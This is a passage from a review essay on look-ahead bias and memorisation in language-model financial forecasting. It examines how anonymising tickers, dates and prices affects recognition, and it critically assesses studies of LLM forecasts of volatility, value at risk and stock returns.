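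Extreme values identify days even without a price level. The S&P 500 fell 12% on 16 March 2020, its only fall of that size since 1987, so a return of −12% is nearly enough to identify the day. Gamma figures also indicate the period, because they averaged about $3 billion in 2020 and $20 billion in 2024 in the 30-day study. A figure of "−$32.9B" therefore suggests recent years even without a price beside it.

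Ordinary returns become distinctive once there are a few in a row. Take the 8,488 trading days from January 1990 to September 2023, assume that returns follow a bell curve with Engle's standard deviation of 0.94%, and round each return to a tenth of a percentage point. On average, a single return then matches about 250 other days. Two consecutive returns match about eight other places in the record, and three match 0.2, so a three-day sequence is usually unique. (Real returns bunch closer to zero, so quiet stretches are somewhat harder to tell apart.)

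A program with a price database could therefore identify almost any window of daily returns. A language model doesn't look up sequences in a database, and it may fail to recognise one that appeared in its training text. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) gives two reasons to expect this. Researchers probably format the numbers differently from the training text, and most data series don't appear there often enough for a model to memorise them.

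Those are good reasons for an obscure series but weaker ones for famous data. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reproduced the entire Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements found in countless programming tutorials, when given its first couple of rows. SPY's price history is closer to Iris than to an obscure series. Researchers can't easily spot overlap with the training data by eye because, as *It's TIME* (2026) points out, a column of numbers has no readable meaning and the same series circulates under different names and in different versions.

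### Removing the clues

Researchers can hide more than the labels, but each change also takes away something that a forecaster might want.

| Change to the snapshot | What it hides | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the price by the flip, so that $485 and $470 become 1.032 | Price level | Closeness to a round number such as $500, where options positions often gather |
| Multiply all prices and strikes by one random number | Price level | Round numbers again, but every return and ratio survives |
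| Divide gamma exposure by its average over the past year | The era | The dollar size of the hedging, which affects how far it moves prices |
| Round returns to whole percentage points | The exact sequence | Differences between a quiet day and a very quiet one |
| Show one day instead of 30 | The sequence | Recent volatility, the best simple guide to tomorrow's |

Changes to the price level do little harm to forecasts. Multiplying every price by 1.07 removes almost nothing a forecaster needs, but it leaves the sequence of returns intact, and a model could still recognise that sequence. The last two changes do more harm. Rounding returns to whole percentage points greatly improves privacy, because a three-day sequence then matches about 200 others under the same assumptions, but it also removes much of the information a volatility model would use.

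For gamma exposure, dividing by the fund's usual daily trading volume may be a better compromise. This hides much of the growth over the years but still shows how large dealers' orders are relative to the market that absorbs them, which is what matters for the hedging theory.

Studies often change only the labels. Regan and Xie kept the price and the flip in dollars, and they don't report asking the model to guess the date, which would have been an easy check. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasting, replaced each company's name with "Entity X" but kept its fiscal periods, currency and revenue figures. It acknowledges more openly that the model may still recognise the company, and describes the masking only as a way to reduce obvious clues.

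### Trading Chinese stocks with the names hidden

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of numerical anonymisation. It introduces KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which language models trade the stocks in the CSI300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The models see prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts.

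The benchmark has four levels of masking:

| Level | Stock | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real ticker | Real date |
| Stock-blind | Alias, such as asset_0042 | Real date |
| Date-blind | Real ticker | Relative day, such as day_+12 |
| Blinded | Alias | Relative day |

A model can also call tools to look up a stock's recent prices or compare several stocks. The software translates the alias into the real ticker, fetches the data and puts the alias back before the model sees the result. Aliases change between runs but stay the same within a run, so that the model can follow a stock from day to day. The software does not alter the market numbers.

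Zhu and colleagues introduce the benchmark by comparing a model's recommendations with and without tickers. With tickers visible, the model recommended buying more of SH601857 (the oil company PetroChina), calling it a "defensive blue-chip". With the tickers hidden and, according to the paper, the same numbers in the prompt, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The researchers conclude that the model was responding to the ticker rather than the data.

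The conclusion is probably too strong, because the benchmark's results suggest that the 25 cases came from a "memory-only" mode. In that mode, the model receives stock identifiers and its account balance but no market data, and the prompt allows it to place no orders if it has no basis for a decision. When the identifiers are labels such as asset_0006 and asset_0013, placing no orders is the only sensible response. In the two modes that provided market data, the same model kept trading when blinded.

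Two other models traded on more days when Zhu and colleagues hid the names and dates. The share of days on which the model placed no order fell from 20% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 18% to 12% for GPT-5.5. So the 25 refusals show that a ticker by itself can prompt a model to trade, but not that models have nothing to base a trade on without one.

### What changed in the models' reasons

The models also had to explain each order. In the bright condition, the main test model justified one purchase by calling Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and another by describing Yangtze Power as a defensive utility. A price series doesn't show that a company makes liquor. In the blinded condition, the explanations mentioned only numbers, such as a 20-day return of 27.4% with low volatility.

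Hiding one label at a time helps separate the effects of tickers and dates. With only dates hidden, the model still wrote about the rare-earth sector. With only tickers hidden, it instead made vague remarks that a stock's valuation was reasonable or its "fundamental support" strong, although it had no data on valuation or fundamentals. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ticker brings in more outside knowledge than the date does. They print 14 explanations and don't count how often each kind occurred, so the evidence is only suggestive.

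A model can also use outside knowledge without knowing the future. Any investor in 2024 knew that Moutai made liquor, so using that fact is not look-ahead bias. Zhu and colleagues consider one explanation especially revealing because it cites a jump by the chipmaker SMIC to its daily price limit on 18 October, a date that they say the price data couldn't supply. But dates were visible in that condition, and one of the benchmark's test periods opened on 21 October 2024, the next trading day, so the model may have read the jump from the latest prices.

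### Could models guess the stock and the date?

A model might recognise a stock without saying so, so Zhu and colleagues also tested recognition directly. They gave ten leading models masked data for 200 stock-date pairs and asked each for five candidate tickers and a date. Here are the scores for five of the models, with those expected from random guessing.

| Model | Ticker in top five | Date within 7 trading days | Date within 90 trading days | Ticker in top five and date within 7 days |
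|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 1.0% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% | 10.5% | 34.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.4% | 16.0% | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.6% | 14.7% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| Random guessing | 1.4% | 1.9% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

No model identified both the ticker and the date in more than 1.5% of cases, and on this basis Zhu and colleagues describe the blinded condition as "near-clean". They say the best scores are within a small margin of chance. The margin is small in percentage points but large in relative terms, since the best ticker score is about seven times the chance level and the best date score is about eight times.

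However, random guessing may be too low a baseline. The masked data still show which of four stock exchange boards a company belongs to, because the models need the daily price limit, which depends on the board. If 30 of the 300 companies were on one board, five random guesses from that board would include the right one a sixth of the time. The paper describes the 200 cases as spread across the four boards, so the board label could explain some of the models' success at identifying tickers. The cases also come from five time periods, and a model that repeatedly gave a date from one of them might beat 1.9% without recognising the data.

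The scores could mean that the models recognised a minority of the cases or that they guessed well about the sample. Zhu and colleagues could check which by shuffling each model's guesses among the 200 cases and scoring them again, separately for each board. If a model scored about the same after the shuffle, it hadn't recognised the data.

Even a 1.5% recognition rate isn't obviously negligible in finance. Suppose a model recognises 1.5% of cases, always gets the direction right on those, and flips a coin on the rest. It will be right 50.75% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.015 between its forecasts and the outcomes. The anonymised trading system in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) produced stock scores whose rank correlation with returns was the same size. Leakage must also be very small in a study that relies on such a small signal.

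Jeon and Lee don't claim that their masking blocks every leak. Their check was to shuffle the scores across stocks, after which the correlation dropped from 0.015 to 0.0004. They take this as evidence that the signal was legitimate, but a signal that came from memory would also have disappeared. Shuffling scores can show that a system distinguishes between stocks, not how it does so. (Shuffling guesses about identity, as suggested for KTD-FIN, answers a different question.)

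"Near-clean" seems a fair description if the worry is that a model recalls what one Chinese stock did on one day. It is less convincing for volatility, because a volatility forecast may need only a rough date, and GLM-5.1 placed nearly half the cases within 90 trading days of the right one, against a quarter by chance. The result also doesn't transfer easily to SPY. Models tend to remember famous series best, and SPY is a very well-known fund. A model in a SPY study would also have to identify only the date, rather than both the date and which of 300 stocks it was shown.

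### Masked text is easier to recognise

Masking works much less well on long documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of earnings calls and replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. One transcript still mentioned production bottlenecks, a large delayed order, design centres and a recent change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture firm Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

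GPT-4o identified the company in every call in the sample by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It got 66% right among the largest third of companies, 41% among the middle third and 31% among the smallest. In KTD-FIN, the best score for a single ticker guess was 3%. The models and markets differ, but the large gap suggests that a description of a business reveals far more about its identity than its recent prices do.

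The model seems to do worse on dates, but the scoring may be responsible. It got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. It got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls, so picking the quarter at random would have got both right about 18% of the time. Of the three companies, only Apple has fiscal quarter numbers that match the calendar quarters in which it holds its calls. For the other two, the scoring may have counted correct fiscal quarters as errors. If so, the masking hid even less than the reported figures suggest.

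Models are less able to recognise companies from shorter texts. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o identified the seven biggest technology companies 70% of the time. Given a single headline, it identified 7.5% of companies in the largest tenth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that this is more than five times the rate from random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. A single masked headline therefore revealed very little about the company's identity, and one day of data probably reveals less than 30 days.

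### The cost in lost information

Anonymisation can also remove information the model would have used legitimately. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may suggest discipline. Once placeholders replace the name and number, the two announcements read the same.

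Wu and colleagues measured the loss by asking GPT-4o-mini to estimate from earnings calls whether Standard & Poor's would downgrade a company's credit rating within a year. They used 2,488 transcripts from after the model's October 2023 cutoff, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. They compared two ways of masking. One used software to find and replace names and numbers. The other used a language model to mask the text, test whether it could still identify the company, and paraphrase the text if it could, for up to three rounds.

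| Version of the transcript | Company still identified | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 percentage points |
| Masked by software | 66.9% | 4.7 points |
| Masked by a language model | 9.0% | 4.9 points |

Both kinds of masking weakened the forecast by about a fifth, although the software method was far worse at hiding companies' identities. When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked scores in the same regression, the masked scores added nothing detectable.

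Restoring either the numbers or the names of people and organisations brought the figure back to 5.8 points, while restoring places raised it only to 4.9. Wu and colleagues also compared the passages the model quoted to support its judgments. They attribute about 40% of the loss to the model choosing different evidence and 60% to it interpreting the same evidence differently.

These results complicate the common practice of measuring memory by comparing a model's scores on named and anonymised data. A model may do worse on masked data because it can no longer recall outcomes or because it has lost useful context. Engelberg and colleagues, who devised the second masking method, treat the difference in scores as an upper limit on the effect of memory. This works if the masking is perfect, but if the model still recognises some of the masked documents, memory raises both scores and the difference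 can understate its effect.

### When anonymised data gave better results

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, first with the company's name and then with the name replaced by "Blahblahblah". For headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, which the model's training covered, trading on the answers to the anonymised headlines was more profitable than trading on the answers to the originals.

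Remembering the outcome should only improve a model's forecasts, so the researchers inferred that something else about the names was making the forecasts worse. They called this the distraction effect. For example, if a headline says only that Google will report earnings tomorrow, a model might answer "good news" because it has learned that Google generally does well. Without the name, the headline is neutral, and the model may rate it as neutral.

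Anonymised headlines no longer had a statistically significant advantage from October 2021 to December 2022, after the model's training ended, though the result was borderline for large companies. Glasserman and Lin conclude that most of the earlier distraction came from knowledge of the future. The later period was much shorter, so a similar effect would have been harder to detect.

The masking was imperfect as well. Glasserman and Lin also replaced product names listed in a Google database, because a name like "iPhone" would identify Apple. But one of their examples hides "Microsoft" and "Xbox" while leaving in "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game.

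Later work gives little reason to expect anonymisation to improve forecasts. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini on headlines from after its cutoff, and the original headlines predicted returns better than the masked ones. The two studies used different models, periods and prompts, so the distraction effect may have been real for GPT-3.5. A newer model might be less influenced by its training data about Google when assessing a single headline.

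### The dispute over financial statements

A similar argument arose over numerical data. In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported that GPT-4 could predict better than human analysts whether a company's earnings would rise or fall, using its balance sheet and income statement with the name and dates removed. When they asked the model to name the company and year, it almost always failed, and they took this as evidence that it wasn't relying on memory to make its predictions.

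Levy challenged that reading by altering the numbers in the statements. According to a summary by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the predictions fell to chance, and the suggested explanation was that the model had been relying on memorised figures. The test is attractive because a small change shouldn't matter much to an analyst but could stop a model from matching the statement to one it has seen. It also doesn't depend on whether the model can or will name the company.

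But altering the numbers can also make forecasts worse for reasons unrelated to memory. If the changes are large, or if assets no longer equal liabilities plus equity, an analyst who didn't recognise the data would do worse too. The fall to chance is therefore evidence of memory only to the extent that the changes preserved the useful information.

A cleaner version would multiply every dollar figure by the same number, which preserves all the ratios and growth rates an analyst would use. On an SPY snapshot, the researcher could multiply the price, the flip and every strike by 1.07, leave the gamma figures unchanged, and ask the model again. A forecast based on the relative distance between the price and the flip shouldn't change. If the forecast does change, the model was probably using the price level, perhaps as a clue to the date. An unchanged forecast wouldn't rule out recognition, because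 the model might still have recognised the sequence of returns, which the multiplication doesn't alter.

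## How well do models forecast volatility and returns from anonymised numbers?

A model that can't recall the outcome still has to forecast better than a simple rule. This is hard for volatility, which simple rules already forecast well, and for returns, which have little predictable pattern.

### The rules to beat

The simplest volatility forecast is today's squared return. If returns follow a bell curve and volatility never changes, its mean squared error is twice that of always forecasting the long-run average. A rolling mean of recent squared returns is a better forecast.

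GARCH, whose formula appeared earlier, is a stronger rival. A variant called GJR-GARCH raises the forecast more after a fall than after a rise. HAR combines three averages of past variance:

$$\hat v_{t+1} = b_0 + b_1 v_{\text{day}} + b_2 v_{\text{week}} + b_3 v_{\text{month}}$$

The three terms cover the last 1, 5 and 22 trading days, and the weights come from an ordinary regression. A standard computer can fit any of these rules in about a second.

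### Forecasting from a week of returns

Asaad, Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could beat these rules. They didn't retrain it. Instead they used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Take seven days of returns and squared returns from the 70% of the data reserved for training, and ask the model for the next day's squared return.
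2. Tell the model the true value, the size of its error and a hint, such as to move closer to the recent average. Let it revise its answer three times, then store the question with the final answer. Do this for 500 cases.
3. Label each stored example "high" if the true value was in the top fifth of the training data, and "low" otherwise.
4. For each test day, average the last three squared returns to judge whether the market is turbulent. Draw five stored examples, with more "high" ones if it is, and put them in the prompt before the new question.

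The model has seen the right answer by the end of step 2, so the stored examples are probably little more than questions paired with correct answers. In step 4 the model answers once, without feedback.

These are the errors for the S&P 500, in units of 0.0001, which is the squared return on a day when the index moves by 1%. "Turbulent" days are days when the actual squared return was above the threshold from step 3.

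| Method | Absolute error, calm days | Absolute error, turbulent days | Absolute error, all days | Root mean squared error, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling mean | 0.73 | 4.13 | 1.41 | 4.87 |
| HAR | 0.25 | 4.85 | 1.17 | 5.36 |
| GARCH(1,1) | 0.71 | 3.86 | 1.34 | 4.80 |
| GJR-GARCH | 0.72 | 3.76 | 1.33 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.87 | 5.09 | 1.72 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, random examples | 0.65 | 3.12 | 1.22 | 4.77 |
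| GPT-4o-mini, matched examples | 0.65 | 2.73 | 1.14 | 4.51 |

Without examples, the model did worse than every rule, including the rolling mean. The same was true for the Nasdaq Composite index and the euro–dollar exchange rate. With matched examples, it had the lowest overall error in all three markets, though not by much. Its absolute error was 2% to 5% below HAR's.

Asaad and colleagues write in their introduction that the method cuts overall error on the S&P 500 by about 27%. That number actually comes from the turbulent days alone, where the method's 2.73 is 27% below the 3.76 of GJR-GARCH. Turbulent days are also a treacherous group to score, because the researchers pick them out by what happened. A rule that forecast a violent day every day would do very well on them. (To be fair, the method also had a lower error than GJR-GARCH on calm days, so it wasn't just forecasting higher numbers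 across the board.)

The 27% may also be too high because the table's figures are inconsistent. For each of the four rules, and for the model without examples, the overall error matches a weighted average in which turbulent days make up a fifth of the test days. For the matched examples, that average is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 2.73 = 1.07, but the table reports 1.14. If the 2.73 is wrong, it should be about 3.1, and the gain on turbulent days shrinks to 18%. If the 1.14 is wrong, the method's overall result is better than reported. The Nasdaq rows don't have this problem.

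HAR also seems to have been at a disadvantage, because Asaad and colleagues fitted it to the logarithm of squared daily returns. If returns follow a bell curve, averaging those logarithms and converting back gives only about 28% of the true variance without a correction. Forecasts that low would do well on calm days and very badly on turbulent ones, which matches HAR's results in the table. GJR-GARCH's root mean squared error is therefore probably the fairest benchmark. The method beat it by 3% on the S&P 500, 8% on the Nasdaq and 4% on the exchange rate. The gain is consistent, but Asaad and colleagues give no margin of error, and a few extreme days can dominate this measure.

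It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. Most of the improvement on the S&P 500 came from having any examples at all, which may have taught the model what size of number to give. Matching the examples to the market's state added less, and a short formula determined that state. Asaad and colleagues don't test the simpler method of forecasting the average of the five answers in the prompt without a language model, which would also give higher forecasts in turbulent markets.

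The prompts contained returns but no price levels. Asaad and colleagues don't say whether the prompts named the asset. They also don't give the test dates, so it's unclear how much of the test came after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. In principle, seven consecutive returns are more than enough to identify a date. But memory probably doesn't explain the results, because a model that recalled the outcomes should also have done well without examples, and GPT-4o-mini did badly without them.

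GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a stronger model might need less help. A language model that can write and run code could even fit a GARCH model to the numbers and report the GARCH forecast. It would then match GARCH, but it would still be unclear whether the language model could improve on that forecast.

### How bad could tomorrow be?

Value at risk is a single point on the range of possible outcomes, in this case the one-in-a-hundred loss. Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues (*In the Beginning was the Word*, 2025) tried to estimate it with three OpenAI models by treating returns as text. They wrote each daily return as a short string of digits, gave the model between 30 and 150 of these strings, and had it continue the sequence 1,024 times. They used the 1% point of those continuations as the estimate.

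The data consisted only of scaled returns, with no names, dates or price levels. The sample covered nine indices and funds, including the S&P 500 and a cryptocurrency index, from October 2021 to March 2024. That whole period is after GPT-3.5's training cutoff, but most of it is before GPT-4o's.

An estimate fails when the actual loss exceeds it, and a good estimate fails on 1% of days. The S&P 500 results with 30 days of input cover 574 days, so a good estimate would fail on about six of them.

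| Model | Failures | Failure rate, S&P 500 | Range over all assets and input lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0.9% | 0% to 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 8.4% | 6.0% to 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 5.4% | 5.4% to 10.9% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o badly underestimated the risk. If returns followed a bell curve, a bank that underestimated volatility by about 30% would have GPT-4o's failure rate of 5.4%, and one that underestimated it by about 40% would have GPT-4's. Both models fell in the red zone of a standard regulatory test for every asset and every input length. Much of GPT-4o's test period was in its training data, but this evidently didn't improve its forecasts.

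GPT-3.5 looks far better, and Pele and colleagues conclude that it is a viable tool for short-term risk estimates. But with 30 days of input, its forecasts of the return itself missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points across the nine assets, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o. Pele and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards large losses. When the input grew to 150 days, the average miss rose to 6.7 points and the failures almost disappeared, because the model forecast a large loss nearly every day. The good result at 30 days seems to come from a bias that happened to be about the right size.

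A program could achieve a 1% failure rate without forecasting anything. It could output an enormous possible loss on 98 days out of 100, chosen at random, and a loss of zero on the other two. Since the market falls on roughly half of all days, the estimates would fail about 1% of the time. The failures wouldn't cluster, so the usual test for clustering wouldn't detect this. A researcher would have to check whether the estimates rise before bad days and stay reasonably small before good ones.

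The width of the models' forecasts also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. On the cryptocurrency index, GPT-4's failure rate fell from 16.4% at a temperature of zero to 4.6% at one. Because temperature has nothing to do with markets, the spread of a model's answers is a poor guide to how uncertain the market is.

GPT-4o did much better when researchers asked it directly for a range. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for "a financial asset" and asked for a low and a high figure that would bracket the next month's return 80% of the time. Over 10,000 cases, the range contained the return 76.9% of the time. This task differs from estimating the worst day in a hundred, but the result suggests that some of GPT-4o's trouble with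 value at risk came from the sampling method.

The relevant baseline is again simple: the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same past returns would have contained the next return 79.0% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly worse, even though it was given those returns. Its answers were better calibrated than those of company finance executives in an earlier survey, but that is an easier standard to meet.

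### What models make of past returns

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested how GPT-4o forecasts direction from past returns. They used about 1,300 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the following week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o the ten stocks' weekly returns over the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank the stocks in the same way.

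GPT-4o ranked stocks higher if they had just gone up, giving the most weight to the latest week and progressively less to earlier weeks. The human contestants did the same. In this sample, however, recent winners tended to do slightly worse than recent losers, so the model's rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed.

Economists have documented this short-term reversal since at least 1990, and GPT-4o's training data surely included descriptions of it. The model still extrapolated, including when Chen and colleagues gave it price charts instead of numbers. Its stated confidence in its rankings averaged 73%, and taking that confidence into account didn't improve the rankings.

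Forcerank closed in 2018, so every contest came well before GPT-4o's training cutoff. If the model had identified the stocks and drawn on training data about their performance, its rankings should have been good. They were poor, so Chen and colleagues seem to have hidden the stocks' identities well enough. The model still had a systematic tendency that made its forecasts worse.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both relied on recent returns when the researchers gave them monthly S&P 500 returns and asked them to forecast the market over the next six months. The two models' answers had a correlation of 0.78. GPT-4o was also too optimistic about individual stocks. It received histories with an average return of 1.4% a month, and its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.2%, while the actual returns averaged 1.15%. Very few of its forecasts were below zero.

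### Buy, sell or hold

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Stock Market Decision-Making*, Mariani, Malakar and colleagues (2026) gave models nearly three years of a stock's daily closing prices and asked what to do with the stock. They covered 150 companies, 50 each from India, the United States and South Africa. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0.

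The prompts included the company's name, the dates and the actual prices, so the data was not anonymised. The forecasts covered one or three months ending in late March 2025, which was probably after all three models' training cutoffs, although the paper doesn't state them. Recall of the outcomes is therefore less of a concern than information about the companies in the training data.

"Buy" counted as correct if the stock then rose by at least 2.5%, and "Sell" if it fell by at least that much. GPT-4.0 had the best average score, 56%, and the paper concludes that it can extract additional predictive signals from prices. That average also includes questions comparing two stocks, on which GPT-4.0 did worse. The table below shows its scores on the single-stock questions, alongside those of two other models. The last column gives the score from always choosing the more common answer, calculated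 from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Question | GPT-4.0 | Best simple rule in the paper | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, one month | 74.7% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| Sell, one month | 60.0% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Buy, three months | 64.0% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Sell, three months | 53.3% | 58.7% | 70.0% |

Always answering "Hold" would have beaten GPT-4.0 on both sell questions. A forecaster could choose that answer in advance, because a fall of at least 2.5% is less likely than not. Averaged over the four questions, GPT-4.0 scored 63%, while giving one fixed answer per question scored 61%.

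The sell questions also have a flaw that could have lowered any model's score. The researchers asked whether to sell the stock at the end of the next one or three months or hold it beyond that point, but they scored the answer by how the price moved during those months. If a model predicted that the price would drop and then recover, it could sensibly answer "Hold", and the researchers would have marked it wrong.

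That leaves the 74.7% for one-month purchases, which looks impressive. But all 150 forecasts cover the same month, and stocks in one country tend to rise and fall together. A model that happened to favour the country whose market went up would get dozens of answers right at once. The evidence is closer to three observations than to 150, and Mariani and colleagues acknowledge that a single test window can't establish that the result would last. (The figures for the other models are also unreliable. Llama 4 Scout's one-month "Buy" score is 60.0% in one table, while the counts in another make it 73.3%.)

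The study also reports that accuracy was highest for the most volatile stocks, but its volatility groups can't be right. It places all 50 American companies, including Tesla and Nvidia, in a group with volatility of no more than 5% a year. The S&P 500 has a volatility of about 15%, and single stocks are nearly always more volatile than the index. All 50 Indian companies are in the "high" group, so the comparison is mostly between India and the United States.

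### Four agents that can't see the ticker

Jeon and Lee's system, BlindTrade, is a more serious attempt to find a signal in anonymised stocks. For each trading day from January 2020 to August 2025, it replaces the names of S&P 500 companies with labels such as STOCK_0026. Four agents then score each stock. They all use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each has its own prompt and its own data from the previous 60 trading days.

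The momentum agent receives the price relative to its recent averages and assesses the trend. The mean-reversion agent looks for stocks that have risen or fallen too far. The risk agent receives measures of how strongly a stock moves with the market and how large its losses can be, along with a description of current market conditions. The news agent receives up to five anonymised headlines, so its input isn't purely numerical. A neural network ranks the stocks using the agents' scores and written reasons, and another program selects which to hold.

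Jeon and Lee compared each agent's scores with returns over the next 21 trading days. They used the information coefficient, the rank correlation between scores and later returns across stocks, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to returns.

| Agent | Raw indicators | Agent's score | p-value for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | −0.019 | +0.001 | 0.58 |
| Mean reversion | −0.005 | −0.000 | 0.97 |
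| News | +0.003 | +0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Risk | −0.006 | +0.011 | 0.0001 |

The two agents that forecast from price patterns found no predictive signal. The risk agent did best, but its correlation was only 0.011, which means it would rank the better of two random stocks first about 50.4% of the time.

Jeon and Lee treat a rise in the correlation as an improvement, even if it only brings a negative number up to zero. They describe this as removing a misleading signal. But a correlation of −0.019 is more useful to a trader than +0.001, because the trader can bet the other way. If the −0.019 is real, the raw momentum indicators weakly predicted reversals, and the language model removed that information.

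The small p-values are also somewhat suspect because the 21-day returns overlap, as do the 30-day windows in Regan and Xie's later study. The 1,403 trading days contain only about 67 separate 21-day periods. Jeon and Lee don't mention correcting for this. If they didn't, a crude correction, dividing the test statistic by the square root of 21, would raise the risk agent's p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.4.

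A rising market could also explain the risk agent's result. Its score runs from 0 for a safe stock to 1 for a dangerous one, so a positive correlation means that riskier stocks earned more. They usually do when the whole market is rising, so the correlation could appear without any forecast about individual companies.

The risk agent's correlation was much higher, at 0.0515, in the first seven months of 2025, which Jeon and Lee call the holdout period. This counts against memory as the explanation, because the model is less likely to have read about 2025 than about earlier years. But the holdout contains only about seven non-overlapping 21-day periods.

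It also may not have been a true holdout. Jeon and Lee say that they kept only those features of the agents' output that "remain informative on holdout". The only period they call a holdout is 2025, and they also use 2025 for the main test of the system. If both refer to the same months, they chose the features by looking at the test results, and the test flatters the system. They may have meant the last three months of 2024, which they set aside for tuning, but the paper doesn't say so. The damage may be limited, since a feature could pass just by having a correlation less negative than that of the raw indicators. (Removing the agents' output lowered the system's Sharpe ratio from 1.40 to 1.14, but this comparison has the same problem.)

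As a final control, Jeon and Lee applied the shuffle described in the previous section to the neural network's combined scores. This can rule out an error in the testing software that rewards any ranking, but it can't distinguish a remembered signal from a genuine forecast. Running the agents with the real tickers and comparing the results would have been more informative. Jeon and Lee list that experiment as future work, so the effect of the anonymisation is unknown.

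The anonymisation was also partial. The agents' prompts included the current date and an instruction not to use any later information, but the earlier experiments on GPT-4o show that such an instruction can have little effect. An agent told that it is March 2020 can recall that risky stocks did badly that month, even without seeing a ticker.

### Seeing patterns in a random market

Nobody knows how predictable real market data is. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) avoided this problem by building a market whose predictability they knew.

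A limit order book is an exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. Traders can add an offer, cancel one, or trade immediately against the best offer on the other side. In the simulated market, the current book determines which events are possible, and each possible event is equally likely to come next. The odds for the next event therefore don't depend on the sequence of events that led to the current book.

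Chen and Glasserman trained language models from scratch on up to 10 million sequences from this market. A model received a starting book and a target book, and had to produce a series of events leading from one to the other. This requires a good grasp of the rules, since cancelling even one nonexistent offer invalidates the whole sequence. The three main models succeeded 95.5% to 99.4% of the time.

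The next test checked whether the models had kept track of the book. The researchers took two histories that end in the same book and had the model continue the first one 30 times. Because the book is the same, the model should rate every one of those continuations as possible after the second history too, and the researchers checked whether it did. The two models trained on random sequences passed for 42% and 48% of the books, and a third, trained on the shortest routes between books, passed for 61%.

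For comparison, Chen and Glasserman made a table that counts how often each event followed each book in the training data. The table reaches a target only 0.7% of the time but passes the second test 99.9% of the time. So the training data contained enough information to pass the second test, but the models failed to learn it.

When the model forecasts whether the next order will be a buy or a sell, its forecast shifts with past events that cannot affect the answer. Chen and Glasserman call this spurious predictability, and they found the same pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the main models have. A trader would see forecasts that vary sensibly from moment to moment, from a model that almost never breaks the market's rules, but those forecasts would be partly responses to noise.

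These were small models trained for the task, so the result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-4o or its successors. It also applies less to single-day snapshots than to long histories, because a snapshot already contains the market's condition and the model doesn't have to reconstruct it. *M3* (2026), a model of real order flow, also receives a snapshot. At the start of each stretch of events, it is given the order book with 100 price levels on each side, but this isn't updated until the stretch ends.

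But the experiment undermines the argument, made throughout the studies by Regan and Xie, that correct and fluent answers about a market's mechanics are a sign that a model's forecasts can be trusted. Chen and Glasserman checked both and found biased forecasts despite near-perfect knowledge of the rules.

### Models trained on numbers

Some forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos, share the architecture of language models but have never learned a language. Chronos sorts numbers into 4,096 bins, treats each bin as a word, and learns to predict the next word in series such as temperatures, taxi rides and electricity use. Papers sometimes call such systems large language models, which is confusing. Chronos can't have been trained on accounts of the 2008 crash or textbooks on options, so its results are very weak evidence of what ChatGPT would do with the same data.

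Valeyre and Aboura (2025), in *Large Language Models for Time Series*, tested the smallest version of Chronos on roughly the 550 largest American stocks from 2002 to 2016. They removed the part of each return that common market factors explain, then used Chronos to forecast the next day's remaining return from the previous 100 days. They found no predictive ability. A portfolio that bought the stocks with the best forecasts and bet against those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio before costs of 0.07, 0.04 or −0.47, depending on how they had removed the common factors.

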